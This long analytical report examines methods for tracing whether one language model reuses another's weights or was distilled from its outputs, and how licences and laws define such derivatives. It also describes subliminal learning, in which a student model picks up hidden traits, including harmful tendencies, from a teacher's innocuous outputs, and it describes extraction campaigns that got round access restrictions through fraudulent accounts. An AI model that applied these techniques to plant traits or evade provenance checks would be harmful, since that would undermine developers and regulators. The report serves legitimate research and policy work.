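In July 2025 a group called Honest AGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's evidence and suggested that Huawei had used upcycling. Upcycling expands an ordinary model into a "mixture of experts", a network with many alternative parts, only a few of which run for each token. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, saying that it had developed and trained Pangu on Huawei's own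 chips and had not continued the training of another company's model.

Yoon and colleagues compared the standard deviations of models' weights rather than the individual weights. In each layer, they calculated the standard deviation for each of the four matrices that handle attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. Plotting these figures from the first layer to the last gives four curves for each model. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

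Comparisons between models and their known derivatives supported the accusation. The curves barely changed when NVIDIA fine-tuned a large Llama model, and they remained similar when Alibaba upcycled one of its own Qwen models. If Huawei did start from Qwen, the 13 trillion tokens of training described in Pangu's documentation might not have erased the resemblance.

Huawei could also defend itself using results from the same paper. Correlations within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. If those models started from separate random weights, as models of different sizes often do, 0.927 is only slightly higher than independent models can reach. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledge that the curves reflect a model's architecture as well as its training history, so similar design choices could explain some of the resemblance.

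The p-values calculated for these correlations test whether two curves are uncorrelated, not whether two models are independent. Over 48 layers, a correlation of 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.0003, yet 0.5 was ordinary among the models in the comparison. A fairer test would be how often unrelated pairs score as high as Pangu and Qwen. Twelve models make 66 pairs. Even if the other 65 were all unrelated and scored lower, the p-value would be 1/66, or about 0.015, and the real uncertainty is greater because each model appears in eleven pairs.

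Later work disagrees about how reliable the method is. On a public benchmark, Zhang and Goldstein found that it detected 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, second only to their own test. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that the method also produces high scores for models of independent origin. The false positive rate evidently depends a good deal on which unrelated models are compared.

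The correlation was a good reason to examine Pangu more closely, but it did not establish that Huawei had copied Qwen. Both models are open-weight, so outside examiners can compare their weights directly. When Zhang and Goldstein chose models for their own experiments, they still classed Pangu's origin as unclear.

### Evidence from the order of training data

Similar replies are weak evidence that a suspect model with closed weights descends from the controlled model. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead look for a trace of the order in which the controlled model saw its training data. Training order leaves a trace because language models remember recent examples a little better than earlier ones.

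Developers normally shuffle their data at random before training. The examiner takes passages from the controlled model's training data, measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether that probability rises with the passage's place in the training order. A model trained independently on the same passages may have memorized them just as well, but the probabilities it assigns should be uncorrelated with the controlled model's training order. Because that order is random, the test gives an exact p-value. To reduce noise, the examiner can subtract the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the same passages.

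Pythia, a family of research models, provides a clean demonstration because its developers trained two versions at each size. They trained one on a large collection of text and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed, shuffled separately. The table shows p-values for several of these models, tested against each training order.

| Model | Order of the full data | Order of the deduplicated data |
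|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 9.6 × 10^-24 | 0.15 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10^-23 |
| Pythia 12B | 1.3 × 10^-184 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, deduplicated | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10^-158 |
| Pythia 2.8B, labelled deduplicated | 1.2 × 10^-60 | 0.91 |

The first four models match only their own order. The last matches the wrong one. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that this model is probably mislabelled and that its developers appear to have trained it on the full data, contrary to its documentation.

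A test that compares outputs does badly on the same models. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied an earlier method, by Nikolic and colleagues, to the two independent versions of Pythia 1.4B. The versions gave the same next token about 80% of the time, while the original and one of its fine-tuned descendants agreed only 77% of the time. The method would have wrongly classified the two versions as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

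The order test still worked well after fine-tuning. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights, the p-value was at most 10^-8 in all but six cases. The three weakest results among the Pythia models came from versions that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. In one OLMo model, a trace of the first pass through the data was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, but detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries.

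The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that reaching a p-value below 0.001 would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The estimate assumes that the service reports the probability of each token. If it returns only text, the examiner can estimate the probabilities from the replies. Doing this with one reply to each of 3 million prompts gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo.

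An examiner who can't query the suspect model may still be able to test text it has produced. The test involves retraining copies of the controlled model on reshuffled data and checking whether the text fits the original better than it fits the copies. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials had p-values above 0.06.

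Getting the necessary records may be the greater obstacle for an agreement. The owner of the controlled model must have recorded the order of its training data, and an outside examiner must see at least part of that record. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a subset, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

A match in the order test shows that the suspect model depends on the controlled model's training run, but not that it contains the controlled model's weights. Text generated by a model carries a faint trace of the model's training order, so a student trained on a great deal of that text might inherit some of the trace. Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't test distilled models. Until someone does, a match is better evidence that the suspect was derived from the controlled model in some way than that it reuses the weights.

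### Shared mistakes and lists of possible ancestors

Other black-box tests don't need the training data. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the controlled model gets wrong, because many good models give the right answers, which makes those answers weak evidence of ancestry. From a pool of 3,000 questions, the method selects 40 where the model gives the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, prefers that answer by a wide margin, and seldom shares it with an unrelated model. The examiner puts these questions to the suspect model with the options in several orders and counts how often it makes the same mistakes.

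In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched the parent on 10. With 40 questions chosen at random, the fine-tuned model matched on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

Zhang and colleagues then compared 56 public models in 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. At a 1% false positive rate, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs, compared with 19.4% for the best of four earlier methods. The advantage was much smaller when the examiner could bypass the suspect model's chat format and send plain text. Checking a suspect model took 38 seconds, and changes to the model's instructions or settings reduced accuracy only slightly.

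These error rates are less reliable than exact p-values. The benchmark had only 672 unrelated pairs, so a 1% false positive rate means six or seven false matches. Zhang and colleagues also measured detection at a threshold derived from those same pairs, whereas the parties to an agreement would have to fix the threshold in advance and check it on new models. The method also relies on the suspect model's developer not having tried to evade it. Zhang and colleagues advise against using a match as the sole basis for enforcement.

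The benchmark's definition of "related" is also wider than weight reuse. It covers any two models linked by derivation, including distilled models. A match could therefore mean that the suspect's developer reused the controlled model's weights or only its answers. If a rule treats the two differently, the examiner would need white-box access or the developer's records to tell which happened.

A model can also have several ancestors, either because someone merged two models or because its parent was itself fine-tuned from another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns a list of possible ancestors instead of a verdict on one pair. The examiner gives the suspect and a pool of candidates the same unfinished sentences and records how closely each candidate's continuations match the suspect's. The examiner then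 tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain if all the candidates were equally similar to the suspect. If it is, the examiner adds that candidate to the list and repeats the test on the rest, until the closest remaining candidate fails.

At a 95% confidence level, the list should contain every true ancestor in the pool at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds in the limit as the number of prompts grows. Qiu and colleagues built their benchmark from 455 models with up to 3 billion weights, much smaller than the models governments have tried to control. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both of them 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

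The guarantee protects against missing an ancestor, but the list may still include models that are not ancestors. To recover exactly the right list, the method needs every true ancestor to be closer to the suspect model than any unrelated candidate is. The two versions of Pythia 1.4B may not meet this condition. One variant of Qiu and colleagues' method compares next tokens much as Nikolic and colleagues did, so if an examiner tested one Pythia version with the other in the pool, the list would probably include the other. Such a list is useful for deciding which models to examine further, which is the role Qiu and colleagues describe for provenance tools.

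### What a match leaves open

A match between two sets of weights doesn't show which model came first. The 21 models that Zhu and colleagues examined belong to six family trees, which can have only 15 parent-child links, so most of the 69 related pairs must have been siblings or more distant relatives, which the test can't distinguish from a parent and its child. If the controlled model was itself fine-tuned from a published base, every other model built on that base would match it, including many whose developers had never had access to the controlled model.

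Other evidence can sometimes settle which model was derived from the other. Reliable publication dates can help, as can checkpoints, the copies developers save during training. The models' structure may also help. Zhang and Goldstein showed that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24. Mistral-7B has only 32 layers, so 16 of them appear twice in SOLAR, and it is hard to see how Mistral could have come from SOLAR. The order test can help too, because a model finished before the controlled model's data was shuffled can't contain a trace of the shuffle. To rule out siblings, the examiner would have to use data from a stage of training that only the controlled model went through.

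Layer-by-layer tests can show which parts of a model came from a parent, but not how much of its ability did. Simple merges are a partial exception. If a developer averages two models and does no further training, an examiner with all three sets of weights can recover the parent's share of the mixture:

*λ* = (*w* − *w*₂) · (*w*₁ − *w*₂) / |*w*₁ − *w*₂|²,

where *w* is the merged model, *w*₁ the controlled model and *w*₂ the other parent. Further training makes this only an estimate, and the examiner may not know who the other parent is. Even an exact *λ* is only a share of the weights, which need not correspond to a share of what the model can do.

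The tests don't measure added compute either, because a short training run with a high learning rate can change a model more than a long run with a low one.

Matching weights also can't establish whether the reuse was authorised. The match between Miqu-70B and Llama 2 doesn't reveal what Meta's licence allowed Mistral to do, or whether Mistral complied with it. Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of both copying and unauthorised use, but even a conclusive match would have supported only the accusation of copying.

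Failing to find a match does not prove independence. Qiu and colleagues propose using a high p-value as a "non-infringement score", but the p-value can also be high because the examiner sent too few prompts or the test was too weak. A negative result from a white-box test that reliably finds descendants is better evidence of independence, unless someone has disguised the model. If an agreement presumes descent, the accused developer could try to rebut the presumption by submitting its starting weights and early checkpoints along with its training records.

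Examiners with access to both sets of weights can prove that two models share trained weights, the central element of a weight-reuse definition, as long as they rule out a shared seed. They can often show which layers match. They usually need dated files or a record of the training order to show which model came from the other, and they need compute logs to check any limit on further training. Whether the developer had permission depends on the licence and the history of its access to the model. An agreement that includes these conditions should require developers to keep the relevant records from the start of training, since nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the finished model.

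## Counting models trained on another model's outputs

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, along with several small models trained on its answers. DeepSeek made two of the small models by fine-tuning mathematics models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A weight-reuse test would class both as descendants of Qwen but not of R1. Yet they got their way of reasoning from R1, and a government that had restricted R1 would want to know whether the restriction covered them too.

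An output test counts a model as a derivative if its developer trained it on the controlled model's answers. The difficulty is that developers constantly use answers from one another's models, from a handful to many millions, and sometimes without knowing it.

### What passes from teacher to student

When a language model writes, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and repeats. A student model can learn from the probabilities, from the finished text, or from the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

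Training on probabilities is the oldest method. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, write the quantity that the student's developer minimises as

(1 − *a*) × *L*(hard) + *a* × *L*(soft),

where *L*(hard) is the student's error on the correct answers in the training data, *L*(soft) is the distance between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, and *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitation counts. Suppose a passage breaks off at "She poured the tea into a". The training data supplies one next word, "cup". The teacher might give 70% to "cup", 20% to "mug" and almost nothing to "violin", so the student learns about many words from one example. Researchers call this extra information "dark knowledge", as *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) notes.

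Customers of a closed-weight model usually see few of its probabilities or none, so most developers train on sampled text. They send the teacher a list of questions, save the replies, and fine-tune the student to predict each reply token by token, a procedure that *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out formally. If the teacher picks token *y* with probability *T*(*y*) and the student gives that token probability *S*(*y*), the student's average loss is

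−Σ *T*(*y*) log *S*(*y*),

which is smallest when *S* equals *T*. Sampled text therefore pushes the student towards the same probabilities, but takes more examples to do it. A definition limited to students that had seen the teacher's probabilities would leave out most distillation of language models, for no technical reason.

Reasoning models add a third source, the working they write out, often at great length. A student model that trains on this working can learn the method as well as the result. Developers of closed-weight models often show customers only a summary of this working, which limits both what a student can learn and what an examiner can detect.

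None of these methods copies the teacher's weights, and a student trained on sampled text can even split words into tokens differently from the teacher. The student's developer may start from random weights or from a third company's model, as DeepSeek did with Qwen. The student can gain any amount of the teacher's ability, depending on the number and choice of questions and on what the student could already do, but a definition has to either include the student or exclude it.

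### Licences and statutes that count the student

The earliest widely used wording comes from the OpenRAIL licences, which the research collaboration BigScience and its partners developed in 2022 for open-weight models with restrictions on use. Their definition of a derivative includes any other model made by transferring patterns of the original's weights, parameters, activations or output "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly". It lists distillation and training on synthetic data as examples. Anyone who distributes such a model must pass on the use restrictions. The licences still govern models released under them, including early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

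Google used almost the same words for the first three generations of Gemma, its open-weight family. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* quotes the terms, whose "Model Derivatives" include any model created by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, operations, or Output of Gemma". The text Gemma produces is not a derivative. Someone can publish a collection of Gemma's translations under a permissive licence, but if another developer trains a model on them to match Gemma's performance, that model falls within the definition and Google's terms are meant to apply to it. Google dropped the clause with Gemma 4, which it released under the Apache 2.0 licence, so the clause now applies only to the older generations.

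Until version 3.1, Meta's Llama licence barred the use of the model's "output or results" to "improve any other large language model", except Llama itself and its derivatives, according to the Llama 3 licence text quoted in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026). Since version 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta has allowed such training, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The change wasn't retroactive, so a developer who still uses Llama 3 under its original licence is subject to the prohibition.

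The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, contained the most detailed statutory clause on these models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer made from one of these by "knowledge distillation", if the new model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. At $2 a chip-hour and the speeds assumed earlier for the Nvidia H100, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

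Each part of that definition could exclude some models trained on another model's outputs. A student as large as its teacher is not "smaller". A developer who rewards the student for attempts that the teacher marks highly is using reinforcement learning, not supervised learning. The phrase about capabilities adds a performance test, so the same training could count or not depending on how well it worked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of California's SB 53, whose definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. The 2025 clause is therefore more useful as a drafting example than as a statement of current New York law.

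The purpose condition in the OpenRAIL and Gemma texts is useful because it excludes a company that uses Gemma's answers to train a spam filter. The old Llama clause also allowed this, but only because a spam filter need not be a large language model. Purpose is hard to prove, though. The RAISE clause relied on size, cost and capability, which an outsider can check more easily but which are weaker evidence of what the student took from the teacher.

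### Whether a licence can bind the student's developer

The open-source community is divided over licences that cover student models. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, participants considered a draft licence with a clause much like Google's. The draft's copyleft condition required anyone who distributed a distilled model to use the same licence, but it did not forbid distillation.

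The objection rests on the Open Source Definition, the Initiative's criteria for judging licences. Criterion 9 forbids a licence from restricting other software. One participant compared the clause to a graphics program whose maker claimed rights over every picture drawn with it, which nobody would accept as open source. A defender replied that the picture is the customer's own work, while a distilled model depends statistically on the licensed one. The defender added that the condition binds only people who accepted it when they downloaded the model, and saw little conflict with criterion 6, which forbids discrimination between fields of use, since the clause would treat all fields alike.

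The reply is persuasive about people who download the model, but it treats the clause as a contract. Copyright gives the clause little support. Legal Layer points out that American copyright protects human authorship, so a developer may have no copyright in what its model writes, and OpenAI assigns whatever rights it has in the output to the customer. Google's definition also covers a model trained on answers collected from public web pages, but that model's developer may never have seen the licence, let alone agreed to it, and a contract does not bind someone who isn't a party to it. The defender on the forum also doubted that the clause would deter many people, given the cost of proving that one model is a distillation of another. OpenMDW, a permissive licence for models, avoids the dispute by placing no conditions on outputs.

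A statute, or a treaty carried into national law, applies to developers whether or not they agreed to it, so it could cover the developer who scraped the answers. But that developer may have had no warning, a problem that contracts mostly avoid and the law would have to address.

### Whether the answers themselves can be controlled technology

A government could try to restrict a model's outputs before anyone trains on them. American export law already covers some of them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the rules on military and dual-use technology apply to information based on what it helps someone build, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked publicly available models from four leading American developers plain questions, and every model produced information that would probably count as controlled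 military data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the information's accuracy.

On this view the exporter is normally the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access. The company can't always rely on the exclusion for published information, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published, and a reply to one customer is not a publication.

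This would do little to control distillation, because it depends on the subject of each answer. A description of a missile's guidance system may need a licence even if nobody trains on it, while a million worked solutions to algebra problems need none, even though they can teach a student model to reason. To restrict those solutions as technology for producing the teacher model, Commerce would have to show that they were necessary to develop a controlled item. Model weights are no longer controlled, because 4E091 has been rescinded.

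### Tracing a student to its teacher

Tests for distillation have improved quickly, but most address an easier problem than an agreement would pose. The examiner has to pick the teacher from a list of candidates, knowing or assuming that it is on the list.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on text from one of five larger "teacher" models, then tried to identify each copy's teacher from its outputs. Comparing the copies' words with the teachers' words barely beat guessing, but comparing grammar worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the committee approved the plan" became "determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun", and looked for sequences of four parts of speech that each teacher favoured. A simple classifier using these patterns picked the right teacher in 51%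 to 71% of cases, depending on the task, against 20% by chance.

Shi and colleagues developed a method for images that needs the student's weights and the ability to query the candidate teachers. It generates artificial inputs that the student classifies with confidence, then finds the candidate whose outputs on those inputs are closest to the student's. They also varied *a*, the weight on imitation. When *a* was below about 0.5, the student could be as close to an independent model with the student's architecture as to its real teacher, and the method failed.

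With language models, some text is easy for every model to predict, which can make the wrong teacher look like a good match. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with an earlier version of the student from before the suspected distillation. For each candidate's answer *y*, they calculate

score = *L*(earlier version, *y*) − *L*(student, *y*),

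where *L* is the average loss per token. The score is high if the student has become much better at predicting that candidate's text. The method chose correctly for all 19 students that the team trained itself, with four candidates, and for seven public models taught by R1, with ten. It needs token probabilities from the student as well as a suitable earlier version, which a company under suspicion may never have released.

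When the examiners removed R1's reasoning and scored only its final answers, accuracy fell to zero for the public models. Those models had learned from the full reasoning, so the same test might still detect a student trained on final answers alone. But an outsider who sees only summaries may be testing with text that differs from what the student learned from. The owner of a controlled model could help by supplying exactly what its customers received.

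Deciding whether any distillation took place was harder than picking a teacher. Rawat and colleagues required the best candidate to beat the second best by a set margin on two sets of questions. This detected 13 of the 19 students, and all six misses were students of the same teacher, a Llama model that does not write out long reasoning. When they removed the true teacher from the list, the test never identified another model as the teacher, provided they had set the margin using the true teacher's students. The test identified a wrong teacher for five of the 19 students when the margin was set without those students, as it would have to be for a newly controlled model.

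*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses grammar again, without the earlier version or the probabilities. It builds a profile of each candidate's sentence patterns, measures the student's distance from it, and compares that distance with the distances between candidates. The method was tested on twelve public models that other groups had made by further training students that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. It traced all twelve to R1, both on mathematics questions and on everyday conversational ones. Rawat and colleagues' method also traced all twelve on mathematics, but it traced none of them on one set of conversational questions and only four on the other.

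Jang and colleagues also tested 19 students in controlled trials and made no false accusations when they removed the true teacher from the list of candidates. That is encouraging, but with only 19 independent trials, the real rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 15% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers also report that the method often fails to pick the exact teacher from a list that includes close relatives, and that later fine-tuning can erase the trace. A negative result therefore does not show that a developer never used the teacher's answers.

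A test that always picks the nearest candidate can also mislead. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the writing of three families, Claude, GPT and Gemini, and correctly matched six public student models to their known teachers. The test assigned between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to its true teacher. When applied to commercial models with no established teacher, it assigned 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts and 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude, and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. These models therefore resemble Claude or GPT about as strongly as the known students resemble their teachers.

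That is a reason to investigate, but Ko and colleagues claim only a resemblance. The developers might have queried Claude or GPT directly, or they might have trained on datasets published by others, another student model's answers, or web pages full of AI-written text. Grok-4.7 and four open-weight models also resembled GPT most closely. If an agreement treated such a result as proof of descent, it could cover much of the industry.

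Two recent designs come closer to what an agreement would need, which is a test, with a known error rate, of whether a suspect model was trained on a named teacher's outputs. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the teacher assigns higher probabilities to the suspect's replies than to those of independent models. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, fine-tuned 50 copies of a small Llama model on a Qwen teacher's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers from a public dataset, then checked which group the suspect resembled. Their test correctly classified every student and every independent model.

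With 50 independent models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 models, which would be very expensive if the suspect is close in size to a leading commercial model. The examiner must also know, from the teacher's logs, some of the questions the suspect was trained on, and must copy the suspect's training procedure. The independent models were trained on reference answers rather than another AI teacher's answers, so the false positive rate is weak evidence of how often the test would wrongly flag a developer who lawfully distilled a different model.

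| Test | What the examiner uses | Candidate teachers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Text | 5 | 51% to 71% correct |
| Shi and colleagues (images) | Student's weights and access to the teachers | 3 or 4 | With 100 inputs, 75% to 89% correct for classifiers and up to 100% for image generators |
| Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities and an earlier version of the student | 4 or 10 | All 26 correct when the teacher was on the list |
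| Jang and colleagues | Text | 10 | All 12 later descendants of R1's students correct |
| Ko and colleagues | Text | 3 families | All 6 correct |
| Chen and Du | Token probabilities or text, query logs and 100 comparison models | 1 | All students detected, with a lowest possible p-value of 0.02 |

Watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer deliberately adds to its model's text, could strengthen such evidence if they survive in the student.

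### Traits that the text does not show

Experiments published by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggest that a student model can learn more from a teacher's outputs than the text contains, which weakens the case for exempting harmless outputs. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The experimenters told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats. In one of Cloud's trials, the share of answers naming owls rose from 12% to more than 60%.

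The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose both start from weights *w*, and training moves the teacher a small distance to *w* + *d*. Its outputs on any input then change by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to close that gap, using squared error, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

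*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the inputs are about, imitation moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, sideways. If the student has a different base, the same weight does a different job in each network, *d* has no corresponding direction in the student, and the guarantee is lost.

The proof covers only one small training step, so it explains why the effect is possible but doesn't predict its size. The 2026 paper's title calls the effect an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only an adapter. The paper mainly analyses open-weight models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues showed that preferences and harmful tendencies can transfer between language models, but they did not show this for expert skills such as finding software flaws.

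The risk is small for most closed-weight controlled models, because outsiders cannot start from the same base model. It is greater if the controlled model was itself fine-tuned from an open-weight model. In that case, an exemption for harmless-looking outputs would be unsafe, although a student built on the same open-weight model would also match the controlled model in a test of weights, because the two share a base.

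### Incidental and second-hand use

Customers will also post the controlled model's answers on the public web, in articles, forum replies and code. A developer who collects web pages for training will pick some up without querying the model or knowing where the text came from. A rule that counted every model trained on any of these answers would eventually cover almost every new model. A drafter could set a minimum share of the training data that these answers must make up, but the developer would then have to recognise the controlled model's text among billions of pages, and no existing test can do that reliably for short passages. Ko and colleagues' method, the best of ten that they compared, chose the right model family out of five for 74% of passages when both the subject and the model version were new to it.

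A condition based on what the developer knew is more workable than one based on quantity. The rule could count answers that the developer obtained from the controlled model, or took from a collection that it knew or should have known contained them. This leaves a gap where one company publishes the answers without saying where they came from and another trains on them in good faith. According to Legal Layer, the second company would have a strong defence under present law too. Some developers can be cleared by the dates of their data, since pages collected before the controlled model's release cannot contain its answers.

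A minimum share also works badly when the developer knows exactly what it used. Suppose a corpus of 10^13 tokens includes 5,000 of the controlled model's answers, each 1,000 tokens long. They make up one token in two million, and removing them would probably make no measurable difference. But the developers of s1.1-32B, one of the public models that Rawat and colleagues tested, considerably improved a Qwen model's mathematics by fine-tuning it on 1,000 problems with R1's worked solutions. Those solutions are also a negligible share of all the text in the model's history, but they mattered because they made up the whole of the last stage of training.

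A definition could therefore set a separate minimum for each training stage. For example, it could cover any model with a fine-tuning stage in which the controlled model wrote more than a tenth of the tokens. Only training records could show whether a developer had exceeded that share. Rawat and colleagues' test could identify the teacher of a student trained on only 32 examples, far too few to transfer much ability, yet their stricter yes-or-no test missed s1.1-32B. The signal's strength depends on the teacher's style, the student and the questions as well as the amount of text, so an examiner can't convert it into a token count.

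A controlled model can influence a student's training without writing any of the text the student trains on. Developers use models to grade web pages, discard poor ones and choose between a student's draft answers. Adhikesaven and colleagues built an AI system to trace such links through the public documentation of four model releases, with a second AI model checking the evidence for each link. Of 1,654 verified links, 350 concerned operations on training data, such as generating, rewriting or filtering it, and 28 concerned inherited weights. In one chain, a Llama 3 model graded web pages for educational value, Hugging Face trained a small classifier on the grades, the classifier selected pages for a mathematics dataset, and SmolLM3 trained on the dataset. It is unclear whether this counts as using Llama's "output or results" to "improve" SmolLM3 under the old licence.

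A decision to keep or discard a page carries at most one bit of information, and a mark from one to five about 2.3 bits, while an answer of 1,000 tokens can carry hundreds or thousands. That is a fair reason to exempt filtering, even of a very large number of pages. Grading during reinforcement learning is harder to decide, because the student's weights change in response to every mark, and over a long run the student can learn much of the grader's judgement. A drafter could limit the number of marks, but Adhikesaven and colleagues note that filtering and judging leave little or no trace in a model's weights, so an inspector would depend entirely on disclosure.

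A student's outputs may also be used to train another model. The 2025 RAISE clause covered a model distilled from one that had passed the 10^26 threshold, but a model distilled from that student was covered only if it qualified by its own compute. A rule with no limit on generations, however, could cover too many models. Adhikesaven and colleagues found chains of up to eight links. Counting only direct links that affected training, they found that Qwen models had contributed to 167 other models and datasets. Some developers did not know about their models' distant ancestors. If a government had restricted a model as popular as Qwen under a rule with no generation limit, the restriction would have reached much of open-weight development within a few years.

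Tests can rarely tell whether a model learned directly from another model's outputs or through an intermediate model. Rawat and colleagues, whose team includes an OpenAI employee, found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B resembled R1 more than any other candidate, and that R1 resembled both OpenAI's o1 and an earlier preview of QwQ. R1 came out between the preview and the final QwQ-32B, which makes part of this pattern easier to interpret. But if R1 did learn from o1, traces of o1 in QwQ-32B could have come through R1 or directly from OpenAI's service. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they leave open which model their test would identify if one teacher model wrote the answers and another rewrote them before training.

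A rule could count a model trained on a derivative's outputs only if its developer knew, or had clear notice, that the teacher model was a derivative. Each developer in the chain would have to label its model as a derivative, much as the OpenRAIL licences require people to pass on their restrictions. The rule would depend on every developer labelling its model correctly. If one left the label off, developers further down the chain would usually have no way to tell that their models came from a controlled one.

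## Restricting the act of extraction instead of the distilled model

A government can avoid tracing chains of student models by regulating how the first developer in the chain obtained the answers. American policymakers took this approach in 2026, when they defined model extraction as a wrongful act and proposed penalties for companies that commit it.

### The campaigns that prompted the proposals

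The main public evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The laboratories got round this by using proxy services that resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

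| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic identified the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use and vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
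| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

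A single request could look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which any business customer might send. Tens of thousands of variations, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, are much harder to explain as ordinary use.

The laboratories extracted very different amounts. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the 16 million exchanges, and DeepSeek for only about 1%. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even if divided among the three laboratories, this total would dwarf the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. An equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large. But if DeepSeek's exchanges were of average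 length, it collected between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. The evidence of large-scale extraction is therefore much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

Other American developers made similar accusations in February. OpenAI told a House committee that it had evidence that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, according to Defense One (2026). Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name the company behind it.

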